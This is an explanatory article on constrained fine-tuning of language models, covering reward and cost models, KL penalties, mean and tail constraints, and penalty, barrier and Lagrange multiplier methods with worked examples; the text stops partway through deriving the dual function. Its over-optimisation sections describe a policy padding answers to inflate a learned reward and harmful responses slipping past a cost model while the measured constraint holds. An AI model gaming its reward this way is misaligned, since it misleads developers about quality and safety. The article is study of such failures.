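# Constrained optimisation against learned reward models: penalty and multiplier methods in fine-tuning

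## What is optimised in fine-tuning, and what a constraint adds

Constrained fine-tuning trains a language model to score well on one measure while keeping a second measure within a limit. The score usually comes from a reward model, a neural network that predicts how highly people would rate a response. The limit may apply to how harmful the responses are, how long they are, or how much the trained model differs from the original. The main techniques for imposing such limits are penalty methods and multiplier methods, which come from constrained optimisation, a branch of applied mathematics that long predates language models.

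Fine-tuning starts from a model that can already predict text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the usual sequence of steps in the method, known as RLHF. Developers first train the model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgements of its responses, fit a reward model to those judgements, and adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action. The language model being adjusted is a policy that produces the response y to a prompt x with probability π(y | x). The reference model, π_ref, is a copy of the language model made before this adjustment, and its weights stay fixed.

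### From comparisons to a reward

Reward models learn from comparisons. An annotator, or another AI model in the annotator's place, sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The network that learns from these choices is typically a language model with a small extra layer, which turns its internal representation of prompt and response into a single number, r(x, y). The Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical model of paired contests, connects the numbers to the choices:

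P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the network scores one response 1.8 and the other 0.6. The difference of 1.2 implies a probability of about 0.77 that an annotator picks the higher-scoring response. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the annotator's actual choice. That loss is 0.26 if the annotator picks the higher-scoring response and 1.46 if they pick the other. Picking the lower-scoring response pushes the two scores together more than three times as hard as picking the higher-scoring one pushes them apart.

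The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding the same constant to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, as Lambert notes. A reward of 1.8 therefore means nothing by itself. This is harmless when the only aim is to raise the score, but becomes a problem when someone wants to keep a learned score below a fixed number.

### Training the policy on the scores

The policy should produce responses with a high expected reward, E[r(x, y)], where the average runs over prompts from a training set and over responses that the policy generates. Nobody can sum over all possible responses, so the algorithm samples some. It relies on an identity, the policy gradient, in which θ stands for the policy's weights:

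∇E[r(x, y)] = E[r(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x)], with all gradients taken in θ

Each training step generates responses, scores them, and adjusts the weights so that each response becomes more probable in proportion to its score. Raw scores make the update noisy, so implementations subtract a baseline, roughly the expected score for that prompt. The remainder is called the advantage. Responses with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely. Subtracting the baseline leaves the gradient unchanged on average.

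The identity contains no derivative of r, so a number for each sampled response is enough. That number can come from a network, a word count, or a program that checks the answer to an arithmetic problem. Many kinds of cost can therefore be used in the same training loop as the reward.

Most current work uses one of two algorithms to do this, according to *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026). The older is PPO, from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which limits how far one batch of samples can move the policy. For each token (a word or part of one), PPO divides its probability under the current policy by its probability under the policy that generated the batch. Once this ratio leaves the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε in the direction the advantage favours, the token's term in the objective becomes constant, so it no longer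 changes the weights. With ε at 0.2, this happens to a token with a positive advantage once its probability has risen by a fifth. The baseline comes from a critic, an additional copy of the model that learns to predict, at each token, the reward still to come.

GRPO, introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), keeps the clipping but drops the critic. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses, and each response's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Four responses with scores of 1, 2, 2 and 3 receive advantages of about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Scores of 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2 receive the same advantages, because the division removes the scale. This method avoids the memory and work a critic requires, but it changes the size of a reward or cost before it reaches the update.

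### Drift and over-optimisation

Training on the reward alone would let the policy move anywhere the scores led it. The usual brake is a charge for distance from the reference model, which developers measure by the KL divergence. For a given prompt,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)], with y sampled from π

The divergence is zero when the two models give every response the same probability. It grows quickly when the policy favours responses to which the reference model gives little probability. Take a prompt with only two possible responses. If the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5 and the policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. Subtracting the divergence from the reward yields the standard objective of RLHF:

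maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the divergence is an average over prompts. The KL coefficient β works as a price. Further drift pays only where it brings in more than β units of reward per unit of divergence. Lambert calls this the most popular form of regularisation in RLHF as of 2026, although many set-ups that train models to reason, with a program checking the answers, switch it off.

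The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates what developers want. Suppose that annotators slightly prefer fuller answers, often with good reason. The reward model learns to associate length with quality. Early in training, the policy learns to give more complete answers, which helps readers. Later, it learns to restate the question, add two caveats and close with a summary, which makes the answers worse but still raises the score.

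This stage of training is called over-optimisation. Further gains on the learned reward come with losses on what the reward was meant to measure. In ordinary overfitting, a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task, whereas the policy with the padded answers scores well on new prompts too. Lambert stresses that the fault lies in the measure, and he thinks RLHF can never fully solve the problem. Researchers have measured how the decline depends on the KL divergence, and limiting this divergence is one of the main uses of a constraint in fine-tuning.

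### The constrained problem

Nobody wants padding, but avoiding harm often conflicts directly with increasing the reward. A full answer to a dangerous question, for example, may be more helpful than a refusal and also much more harmful. In *Safe RLHF*, an early constrained version of the method, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) therefore asked annotators to rank each pair of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings train the reward model, and the harmlessness rankings train a cost model, C(x, y), whose score rises with the harm in a response.

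If the cost model were trained only on comparisons, it would have the floating zero described above. The annotators also labelled each response as safe or unsafe, and an extra term in the training loss pushes the scores of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe ones below it. This gives a limit on the cost a meaning that people can check against the labels.

The simplest way to use a cost is to multiply it by a fixed weight w and train on r − wC. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* that work with GRPO has mostly handled several objectives this way, with weights chosen by hand. A fixed weight sets how much reward offsets a given amount of harm, but the total harm depends on how much reward the policy can gain by accepting a little more of it, which developers learn only by training. The effect of the weight also depends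 on the scale of the scores. If a new reward model spreads its scores twice as widely, the same w penalises harm half as much relative to reward.

A constraint reverses the order. The developer states the acceptable amount, and the exchange rate follows from it:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ d

The threshold d is the highest expected cost allowed. A policy is feasible if its expected cost E[C(x, y)] is at most d. Otherwise, its violation is the amount by which the expected cost exceeds d. If there are several requirements, each has its own cost (C₁, C₂ and so on) and threshold. The methods that solve the problem use two more symbols, λ and ρ. The multiplier λ is a weight on the constraint that the algorithm raises when the constraint is violated and lowers when the expected cost is below d. The penalty coefficient ρ is the weight on a function of the violation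 that is zero whenever the constraint holds.

Sign conventions vary between papers. Dai and colleagues write the constraint as E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0, so their d is the threshold with its sign reversed. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) states each requirement as a minimum on a reward, such as an average harmlessness score of at least b. Setting the cost to the negative of that score and d to −b gives the form above.

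In reinforcement learning, a problem of this form is called a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, a rule for how actions lead from one state to the next, and a reward. The constrained version adds cost functions, with a threshold on the expected total of each. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) apply this to text in *LACONIC*, a study of response length. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the language model. RLHF is a rather degenerate case, because the next state is just the old text with one token added and the reward usually arrives once, for the complete response.

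The constraint limits the expected cost, so individual responses can exceed the threshold. If 95 responses in a hundred have a cost of 0 and the other five have a cost of 10, the average is 0.5, and the policy satisfies a threshold of 0.5 despite the five bad responses. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) makes the same point for agents with a spending limit: a bound on expected cost does not directly express compliance on each request. Dai and colleagues began by requiring every response to every prompt to be safe. They replaced this with a constraint on the average because reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee the stricter requirement.

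### Three kinds of constrained quantity

The constraint has the same form whatever C measures, but the quantities that developers constrain fall into three kinds, which differ in how far anyone can trust the measurement.

Some cost functions, such as the number of tokens in a response, can be calculated exactly with very little compute. Liu and colleagues use this count to hold the average response of a small mathematics model to 2,000 tokens. They limit the average rather than each response because an olympiad problem needs more room than simple arithmetic. A format check is also exact. It returns 1 for a response that breaks the required format and 0 otherwise, so the expected cost is the share of malformed responses, and a threshold of 0.01 allows one in a hundred. The average over all prompts is still estimated from a batch, but each value in that average is correct.

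The KL divergence is a property of the whole distribution, so it has to be estimated by averaging over many sampled responses. The value for each response is the difference between two log-probabilities. In the two-response example, this difference is 0.59 for the common response and −1.61 for the rare one, while the true divergence is 0.37 and can never be negative. The divergence also changes with every update because it depends on the policy's probabilities, but the error in estimating it is ordinary sampling error, which shrinks with more samples.

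When a constraint uses a learned quantity such as a harm score, drawing more samples gives a more precise estimate of the cost model's average score but does not correct the model's errors about harm. Training also tends to make these errors more common, because it favours responses with a high reward and a low cost score, and harmful responses that the cost model wrongly scores as safe often have both. The average cost score can therefore satisfy the constraint at the end of a run in which actual harm has increased.

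Classical constrained optimisation was built for smooth functions that one can evaluate exactly and with little computation. Part of its structure carries over to language models. Expected reward and expected cost are linear in the probabilities that a policy gives to its responses, and the KL divergence is convex in them. The problem is therefore concave over the set of all possible policies, which is the case where the theory is strongest. However, training adjusts a network's weights rather than these probabilities, and Li and colleagues point out that the problem is not concave in the weights. How much of the rest of the theory still applies when trained networks supply the reward, the cost and the policy?

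## Stating a requirement as a constraint

Before that theory applies, a developer has to turn a requirement, such as refusing to help with serious crime, into a number and a limit on that number. An algorithm can solve the resulting problem perfectly and still produce a harmful model if the developer chose the number or the limit poorly. Some requirements may not need a limit.

### Fixed weights and limits

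The usual alternative to a constraint is to maximise r − wC with a fixed weight w. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that this is often the wrong default in deep learning when a requirement is non-negotiable. They start with a problem that can be solved by hand, minimising cos x subject to sin x ≤ 0.5, with x between 0 and π/2. Here the reward r is −cos x, the cost C is sin x and the limit d is 0.5.

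On this interval the cosine falls and the sine rises as x grows, so the best feasible point is the largest x that the constraint allows, x = arcsin 0.5 ≈ 0.52, where cos x ≈ 0.87. The multiplier λ is the weight on sin x that makes the slope of cos x + λ sin x zero at this point. The slope is −sin x + λ cos x, so λ = 0.5 / 0.866 ≈ 0.577.

Now suppose the developer drops the limit and minimises cos x + w sin x with a fixed w. The second derivative, −cos x − w sin x, is negative between the two ends of the interval, so the minimum is always at an end. The sum equals 1 at x = 0 and w at x = π/2. Any weight below 1 gives x = π/2, where the sine is 1, twice the limit. Any weight above 1 gives x = 0, where the sine is 0, well within the limit, but the objective is 1 instead of 0.87. Even the correct multiplier, 0.577, fails as a fixed weight, because the sum then reaches its maximum, 1.15, at the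 right answer.

The shape of the trade-off causes this failure. The pairs (cos x, sin x) form a quarter of a circle that bulges away from the origin. Minimising a weighted sum is like sliding a straight line towards the origin until it leaves the arc, and the last point it touches is always one of the ends. A developer cannot easily check for such a bulge in advance, because finding the trade-off near the limit means solving the constrained problem. With a multiplier, Ramirez and colleagues recovered the right x at every limit they tried, but only after damping the multiplier's updates. Language models avoid part of the difficulty, because a policy that chooses at random between two behaviours can reach any weighted average of their rewards and costs.

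A suitable weight often exists, but finding it takes repeated training runs. Ramirez and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits with at most 50% of its connections active. A weight of 0.001 left 84.5% of them active, and a weight of 1 left 25.3%. Five more runs narrowed the range until a weight of 0.221 gave 50.5%, within their tolerance of one percentage point. Seven runs take little compute for a digit classifier but a great deal for a language model. All seven networks scored at least 99.96% on the training data, so the poor weights did not visibly harm performance here.

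In another test by Ramirez and colleagues, a linear classifier had to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights from 0 to 100, and none gave exactly 70%. A weight of 1 gave 54%, and the next weight, 2.15, gave 75% but cut accuracy to 74%. They then used the same 20 values as step sizes for a multiplier, and 15 of them reached 70% with an accuracy of 84%. They concede that a finer search may well find a good weight between 1 and 2.15, and the multiplier settled at 1.83. The multiplier is easier to tune because many step sizes lead to the same answer, while each weight leads to a different one.

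These demonstrations are small, and none involves a language model. The closest test on a language model is from 2023, when Dai and colleagues compared their multiplier with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100 on a 7-billion-parameter model. They used GPT-4 to compare the responses with those of the starting model. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but fell short of the multiplier. Seven values over four orders of magnitude is a coarse search, so they may have missed a better weight.

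The remaining argument of Ramirez and colleagues is about accountability. Someone who lowers a weight relaxes the requirement, but the change looks like ordinary tuning, and there is no stated level to check the result against. In their example, a language model that should give no unsafe responses ends up giving a few in return for slightly more helpfulness, and nobody wrote down that trade. A threshold can also change, but anyone who reads the settings can see how. Dai and colleagues tightened their requirement by setting the threshold at 0 in the first of three rounds of training and at −3 in the other two.

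### When a weight is the better choice

Ramirez and colleagues accept that a weight suits a soft preference, a regulariser, one objective among several, or a proxy with no clear threshold, where a hard limit would impose a sharper cutoff than the problem has. The KL term in RLHF is a regulariser, so a fixed β is compatible with their position unless the developer wants a specific limit on drift. Their criticism also does not apply to classical penalty methods, which penalise the violation of a limit rather than the constrained quantity itself.

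They also consider practical objections. One is that a weighted sum works with standard training code and needs no extra variables. They reply that a multiplier keeps most of this convenience, and in their two timing tests it lengthened runs by about 5% and under 2%. Another objection is that moderate tuning may give an acceptable balance. They answer that an acceptable balance can still violate a non-negotiable requirement.

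Ramirez and colleagues reply less convincingly to the objection that constrained training is difficult. In deep learning, small batches give noisy estimates of the constraints, and a multiplier may oscillate or diverge unless the developer adds damping, which has its own settings. They point out that the weighted sum is just as noisy and non-convex. That is true, but a constant weight cannot oscillate, and an unstable multiplier could spoil an expensive run that would have finished with a mediocre weight. They also grant that a model can meet a limit on its training data and break it on new data. Weights offer no better protection against this, so the objection favours neither method.

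### What to bound

Once a developer has decided on a limit, the next decision is which feature of the cost to limit. Most work on language models limits the mean, which can leave whole groups of prompts above the threshold and not only stray responses. Take 100 prompts. On 90 of them every response has a cost of −1, and on the other ten every response has a cost of +8. If scores above zero count as harmful, the model gives harmful answers to a tenth of the prompts. Yet the mean cost is (−90 + 80) / 100 = −0.1, which passes a threshold of 0. Other ways of stating the requirement give different verdicts:

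| What the constraint bounds | Condition | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | E[C(x, y)] ≤ 0 | −0.1: passes |
| Mean cost on each prompt | mean over y at most 0, for every x | 8 on ten prompts: fails |
| Cost of each response | C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every x and y | 8 for a tenth of responses: fails |
| Share of harmful responses | P(C(x, y) > 0) ≤ 0.01 | 0.10: fails |
| Mean of the worst tenth | at most 0 | 8: fails |
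| Whole distribution | no worse than the reference model at any rank | depends on the reference model |

Training can drift towards this kind of compliance because the mean counts every unit of cost equally. Lowering the cost on each of the 90 safe prompts from −1 to −1.5 reduces the mean by 0.45, as does lowering it on each of the ten harmful prompts from 8 to 3.5. If adding warnings to already harmless answers is easier than making the harmful ones safer, the policy can meet the limit that way.

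*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this effect safety compensation. In its experiments, about a third of the responses in each batch were still unsafe late in training under a mean constraint, compared with only a few when the constraint applied to each response. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) found in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* that their starting model had a mean cost of about 0, even though their cost model scored only 55% of its responses as safe. That starting model would have roughly met a mean constraint with a threshold of 0 before any safety training.

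A constraint on each prompt stops safe responses to some prompts from offsetting unsafe responses to others. *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) argues for this approach because language models do worse on inputs that are hard or rare in the training data, and an average hides violations on those inputs. In one of the paper's set-ups, the probability of a refusal must exceed one threshold on every harmful prompt and stay below another on every harmless prompt. Each training example then has its own multiplier, which requires a different algorithm. A prompt that first appears after training has no multiplier, so whether the model meets the constraint on it depends on how well the model generalises.

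Responses to the same prompt can also offset one another. Nine responses that score −2 and one that scores +8 average −1, so a prompt can satisfy a limit on its mean score even if one in ten of its responses is harmful.

**Each response.** Requiring C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every response, as Dai and colleagues first intended, rules this out. *Rectified Policy Optimization* restates that requirement as an average, by replacing negative costs with zero:

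E[max(C(x, y), 0)] ≤ 0

A quantity that is never negative can average zero only if it is zero almost everywhere, so the two statements are equivalent. In the example, the new average is 0.8, and the 90 safe prompts cannot lower it.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also replaces negative values with zero, but only after averaging, so its penalty is zero in the example and the ten harmful prompts pass. The paper states that it enforces safety in expectation. It avoids a limit on each sample because training would then depend on the worst violation anywhere in the space of responses, which makes the optimisation brittle. The strict version is also difficult to satisfy exactly, because a language model normally gives some probability, however small, to every sequence of tokens. If even one possible response is harmful, such a model violates the condition, and a developer has to allow a small positive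 threshold.

**The share of harmful responses.** If the cost is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for any other, its mean is the share of harmful responses. This share is easy to explain and to check against human labels, but it counts a mildly rude answer the same as instructions for a weapon. Hounie and colleagues object to limits of this kind because a violation can be arbitrarily large as long as it is rare.

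**The tail.** Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, takes severity into account by averaging over only the worst outcomes. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) defines it for rewards, where the worst outcomes are the lowest scores, and describes a version of RLHF that maximises this average instead of the overall mean. For costs, the worst outcomes are the highest scores. If a is the fraction to average over, then

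CVaR = min over t of { t + E[max(C − t, 0)] / a }

The formula turns a statement about ranks into an ordinary average, which a training loop can estimate. In the example, the worst tenth has a mean of 8. For the worst fifth, the best t is −1, and the formula gives −1 + 0.9 / 0.2 = 3.5, which is the average of ten prompts at 8 and ten at −1. A smaller fraction focuses on rarer harm but leaves less data. In a batch of 512 responses, the worst hundredth contains about five responses.

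### Bounding the whole distribution

A developer who does not want to pick one fraction can compare the new policy's whole cost distribution with the reference model's. Suppose both models answer the same prompts, and we sort each model's costs from lowest to highest. If the new policy's cost is no higher than the reference model's at every rank, the new policy is at least as safe in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance, which means it exceeds any given level of harm no more often than the reference model does.

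Dominance is a demanding condition, and two distributions often fail it in both directions. Chittepu and colleagues therefore train on a substitute in their method, RAD. With Q(q) for the cost below which a fraction q of responses fall, RAD requires

∫ max(Q_ref(q) − Q_π(q), 0) dq ≥ κ, with q running from 0 to 1

The integral adds up the improvements over the reference model, and κ is the total that the policy must reach. Ranks at which the policy is worse than the reference model contribute zero.

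This omission makes the substitute much weaker than dominance. Suppose every response from the reference model costs 0, and the new policy has 90% of its responses at −12 and 10% at +8. The improvements add up to 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, which exceeds κ = 10, so the policy satisfies the RAD condition even though its worst tenth of responses has become far more harmful. The policy also satisfies an ordinary mean constraint with a threshold of −10, because the mean has fallen by 10. When all ranks have equal weight, any policy that lowers the mean by κ also satisfies the RAD condition, so the condition is looser than the mean constraint it replaces. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee holds only once the worsened ranks vanish, and report that these usually shrink towards zero as training converges.

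RAD can also weight the ranks unequally. Putting all the weight on the highest tenth of costs gives the CVaR of that tenth, while other weightings rise smoothly towards the worst responses. Chittepu and colleagues compared seven weightings, with κ = 10, against a mean constraint with a threshold of −10 on a 3-billion-parameter model. The cost model scored 93% of responses as safe under the mean constraint, 92% under RAD with equal weights and 97% under RAD with all the weight on the worst tenth. The gain therefore seems to come from emphasising the tail. However, the tail-weighted policy's responses won reward-model comparisons less often than the mean-constrained policy's.

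The cost model that scored these responses had also supplied the training signal. A separate judge, GPT-4o-mini, compared the policies' responses to adversarial prompts not used in training. The policy with all its weight on the worst tenth won 28.6% of comparisons with the mean-constrained policy and lost 24.9%, a gap smaller than the variation between the three training runs. A weighting that rose exponentially did better, with 28.0% wins and 19.9% losses. The two methods also used different reinforcement learning algorithms, so the form of the constraint may not explain the whole difference.

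### What a threshold means

A threshold on a learned score depends on the network that produces the score, whereas a threshold of 2,000 tokens means the same thing whichever model writes the text. In the cost model of Dai and colleagues, zero separates safe from unsafe, and a response with cost C has an estimated probability σ(C) of being labelled unsafe by an annotator. This probability is 50% at a cost of 0, 27% at −1 and about 5% at −3. The boundary also reflects the annotators' instructions, which were to label a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm.

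These percentages apply to single responses, so a mean of −3 does not imply that 5% of responses are harmful. For example, 75 responses at −7 and 25 at +9 also average −3. The scores are also imperfect. The cost models of Dai and colleagues agreed with the safety labels on 96% of test responses in the first round, but on only about 85% in the next two, after the researchers added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. A response that scores just below zero may well be unsafe.

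Ramirez and colleagues say that thresholds transfer between models more easily than weights do, because a threshold has the units of the quantity it limits. This holds for tokens or the share of active connections, but mostly fails for a learned cost, because a threshold of −3 depends on the scale of the scores just as a weight does. Only a threshold of 0 is unaffected by a change of scale, and it transfers only if the new network places its zero at the same level of harm. Developers can relate the threshold to harm by sampling responses from policies with different mean costs, asking people to label them, and choosing the threshold from the share they judge harmful. Dai and colleagues collected such labels after training and found that the harmful share on their evaluation prompts fell from 53% in the starting model to 2.5% after three rounds.

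### Checking that the threshold is attainable

A threshold may also be too low for any policy to meet. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that some policy has an expected cost strictly below the threshold. This assumption, called the Slater condition, is slightly stronger than feasibility and ensures that solving for the best multiplier also solves the constrained problem. The per-response constraint E[max(C, 0)] ≤ 0 can never satisfy the condition, because its left side cannot be negative.

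Some feasibility checks need no training. If the reference model's mean cost is below d, the reference model is itself a feasible policy. If not, the developer can draw, for example, 16 responses to each prompt from the reference model and keep the one with the lowest cost. This procedure is also a policy, so an average cost below d shows that the threshold is attainable, at least as measured by the cost model. An average above d does not show that the threshold is unattainable, since training may find responses that the reference model rarely gives. Ramirez and colleagues note that a multiplier that keeps growing throughout training is a warning that the policy cannot satisfy the constraint.

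If harm is the only constraint, a policy that refuses every request will usually satisfy it, so feasibility is easy to achieve. Once a second constraint limits refusals, a feasible policy may not exist, because the same policy has to satisfy both.

Constraints on each prompt fail more easily, since a single mislabelled or unusually hard example can make the whole problem infeasible. Hounie and colleagues let the threshold on each example rise by an amount u, and add a penalty proportional to the average of u² to the training objective. Squaring u penalises large increases disproportionately, so the method limits both how often and how badly the policy breaks the original threshold. However, the penalty has a fixed weight that the developer has to tune.

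### Choosing the objective

The same quantity can often serve as either the objective or a constraint. Liu and colleagues maximise reward and limit response length. When Hounie and colleagues train a model to rank search results, they instead minimise the length of the passages it favours and constrain the quality of the ranking. Their safety set-up uses no reward model; the objective is to stay close to a helpful but unsafe reference model, subject to limits on refusals.

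The choice of which quantity to constrain determines which one the developer can predict. A developer who limits harm knows roughly how much measured harm to expect but learns only after training how much helpfulness remains, while setting a minimum level of helpfulness makes harm the uncertain quantity. A quantity with a natural limit, such as a memory budget or a legal maximum, therefore belongs in the constraints, and the objective should be something where more is always better. A learned reward does not meet that standard well because of over-optimisation, and the score at which over-optimisation begins can serve as a threshold on the reward.

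## How penalty, multiplier and augmented Lagrangian methods work on an exact problem

A developer who has chosen an objective and a limit still needs an algorithm that respects the limit. Most classical methods build the constraint into the objective so that an unconstrained optimiser can solve the problem. Powell (2009) recalls in *On nonlinear optimization since 1959* that this became attractive in the 1960s because new gradient-based algorithms had made unconstrained problems far easier to solve. Fine-tuning is similar, since PPO and GRPO also maximise a single score.

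A problem small enough to solve by hand shows what each method does:

maximise r(x) = 2x − x²/2 subject to x ≤ 1

A single number x stands for the policy and r(x) for the expected reward. The cost is x, and the threshold d is 1. Let v = x − 1 be the cost minus the threshold, so a positive v is a violation and a negative v is slack.

The slope of r is 2 − x. Without the limit, the best choice is x = 2, where the slope is zero and the reward is 2. The reward rises up to that point, so the best feasible choice is x = 1, with a reward of 1.5.

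At x = 1 the reward still has a slope of 1, and this slope is the true multiplier. It measures how fast the best reward rises as the constraint is loosened, so raising the threshold from 1 to 1.01 would raise the best reward by almost 0.01.

### Quadratic penalties

The quadratic penalty method subtracts the square of the violation, with a weight of ρ/2:

maximise 2x − x²/2 − (ρ/2) max(0, x − 1)²

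Above the limit, the slope of this objective is 2 − x − ρ(x − 1). Setting it to zero gives

x = 1 + 1/(1 + ρ)

With ρ = 9 the answer is 1.1, which exceeds the limit by 0.1. The violation falls to 0.01 with ρ = 99 and to 0.001 with ρ = 999. No finite ρ removes it, because the squared penalty has zero slope at the limit while the reward is still rising there. At ρ = 9, crossing the limit by 0.01 raises the reward by about 0.01 and adds a penalty of only 0.00045.

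A large ρ makes the problem badly conditioned, meaning that its curvature is much greater in some places or directions than in others. Gradient ascent needs steps small enough for where the curvature is greatest, which are far too small elsewhere. In the example, the curvature is 1 below the limit and 1 + ρ above it, so a suitable step size is 1/(1 + ρ). Starting from x = 0, gradient ascent then crosses the limit after 7 steps if ρ is 9, and after 693 steps if ρ is 999.

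The same difficulty arises in problems with many variables. *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods*, a chapter of Nocedal and Wright's textbook on optimisation, shows that as ρ grows, the curvature increases in some directions and stays constant in the rest. Powell compares the result to a landscape with cliffs. An optimiser easily reaches the foot of a cliff, but then has to move along it, which is slow.

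He also gives a formula for the slowdown. On a quadratic function with curvatures in the ratio M to m, steepest descent shrinks the error by a factor of (M − m)/(M + m) at each step, even with the best possible step lengths. A ratio of 10 requires about 12 steps for each further correct digit, and a ratio of 1,000 requires about 1,150.

Practitioners therefore raise ρ in stages and start each stage from the previous solution. Nocedal and Wright suggest multiplying ρ by 10 if the last stage took little computation and by only 1.5 if it took a lot. If ρ starts too low, the optimiser can diverge. One of their examples amounts to maximising 5x² subject to x = 1. For any ρ below 10, the reward outgrows the penalty as x increases, so x grows without bound. Powell gives an example with a cubic objective in which no ρ is large enough to prevent this.

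The failed answer still gives a fair estimate of the multiplier. At x = 1.1 the slope of the penalty exactly balances the slope of the reward. The penalty's slope there is ρv = 9 × 0.1 = 0.9, and the true multiplier is 1.

### Exact penalties

An exact penalty charges for the violation itself instead of its square:

maximise 2x − x²/2 − ρ max(0, x − 1)

This is also called a hinge penalty because its graph is flat at zero up to the limit and then rises in a straight line. Just above the limit, the slope of the objective is 1 − ρ. With ρ = 0.5, the slope is still positive there, and the maximum lies at x = 1.5. With any ρ above 1, the objective falls past the limit, so the maximum is exactly x = 1. If there are several constraints, ρ must exceed their largest multiplier.

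A fixed weight w on the cost has no such margin for error. Maximising 2x − x²/2 − wx gives x = 2 − w, which is right only if w is exactly 1. The hinge still gives the right answer when its coefficient is larger than necessary, because it is zero below the limit and so does not push x below it.

The drawback is the kink at x = 1, where the slope jumps from 1 to 1 − ρ. The gradient doesn't shrink near the maximum as it would on a smooth function, so the steps don't shrink either. With ρ = 3 and a step size of 0.1, gradient ascent keeps bouncing between about 0.8 and 1.1. Smaller steps narrow this range but take longer to get near the maximum.

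Nocedal and Wright prove that a penalty of this general type must have a kink to be exact. A smooth penalty that is lowest at the limit has zero slope there, so it cannot offset the slope of a reward that is still rising. Classical software handles the kink by building it into a simplified model of the problem at each step, with extra variables for the violations.

The developer also has to choose ρ without knowing the multiplier it must exceed. The simplest scheme multiplies ρ by 5 or 10 until the answer is feasible. This can take many rounds if ρ starts too low, and the objective is hard to optimise if ρ ends too high. According to Nocedal and Wright, such penalties fell out of favour in the 1990s because ρ was hard to choose, until better rules for updating it revived them.

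### Log barriers

Barrier methods keep the optimiser inside the limit from the start. A log barrier adds a term that falls to minus infinity as x approaches the limit, for example μ log(1 − x), with a small positive weight μ. In the example, μ = 0.11 gives x = 0.9 and μ = 0.0101 gives x = 0.99, so the answer approaches 1 from below as μ shrinks. Every point on this path is feasible, which neither kind of penalty guarantees. However, the method needs a starting point strictly inside the limit and cannot handle equality constraints. A tiny μ also makes the problem badly conditioned. Powell reports that barriers and penalties both became unpopular in the early 1970s for this reason, although later research on interior-point methods, which follow the same path of barrier solutions, returned to barriers.

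### The Lagrangian and its saddle point

Multiplier methods treat the weight on the constraint as a second unknown. They start from the Lagrangian:

L(x, λ) = 2x − x²/2 − λ(x − 1), with λ ≥ 0

In fine-tuning, the same construction gives L(π, λ) = E[r] − β KL − λ(E[C] − d). For any given λ, this is the fixed-weight objective plus the constant λd. But here we also optimise λ, choosing π to maximise L and λ to minimise it.

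If x is within the limit, the term −λ(x − 1) is zero or positive, so L is smallest at λ = 0, where it equals r(x). If x is over the limit, L falls without bound as λ grows. Choosing x to maximise the lowest value of L over λ therefore solves the original problem, because any violation makes that value −∞. The multiplier λ cannot be negative, because it would then reward the optimiser for violating the constraint.

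The solution is a saddle point, a pair (x*, λ*) at which neither variable can gain by moving alone:

L(x, λ*) ≤ L(x*, λ*) ≤ L(x*, λ) for every x and every λ ≥ 0

In the example, the saddle point is at x = 1, λ = 1. When λ = 1, the Lagrangian is 1 + x − x²/2, which reaches its maximum of 1.5 at x = 1. When x = 1, the Lagrangian equals 1.5 for every λ. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (Sohrabi, Ramirez et al., 2024) describes the search for such a point as a zero-sum game in which one player chooses x and the other chooses λ.

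When the functions are smooth, a saddle point satisfies four conditions. The slope of L in x is zero, the constraint holds, λ is not negative, and λ × v = 0. The last condition means that a constraint with slack has a multiplier of zero. If the limit were x ≤ 3, for instance, the solution would be x = 2 with λ = 0. Textbooks call any point that satisfies all four conditions a KKT point, after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker. In problems that are not concave, a KKT point may be only a local solution or not a solution, but it is usually the most that an algorithm is guaranteed to find.

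### Dual ascent

One way to find λ is to solve the problem in x completely for each λ and see what happens. The result is the dual function, D(λ), the largest value that L can take for a given λ. In the example the best x is 2 − λ, and substituting it into the Lagrangian gives

D(λ) = 2 − λ + λ²/2

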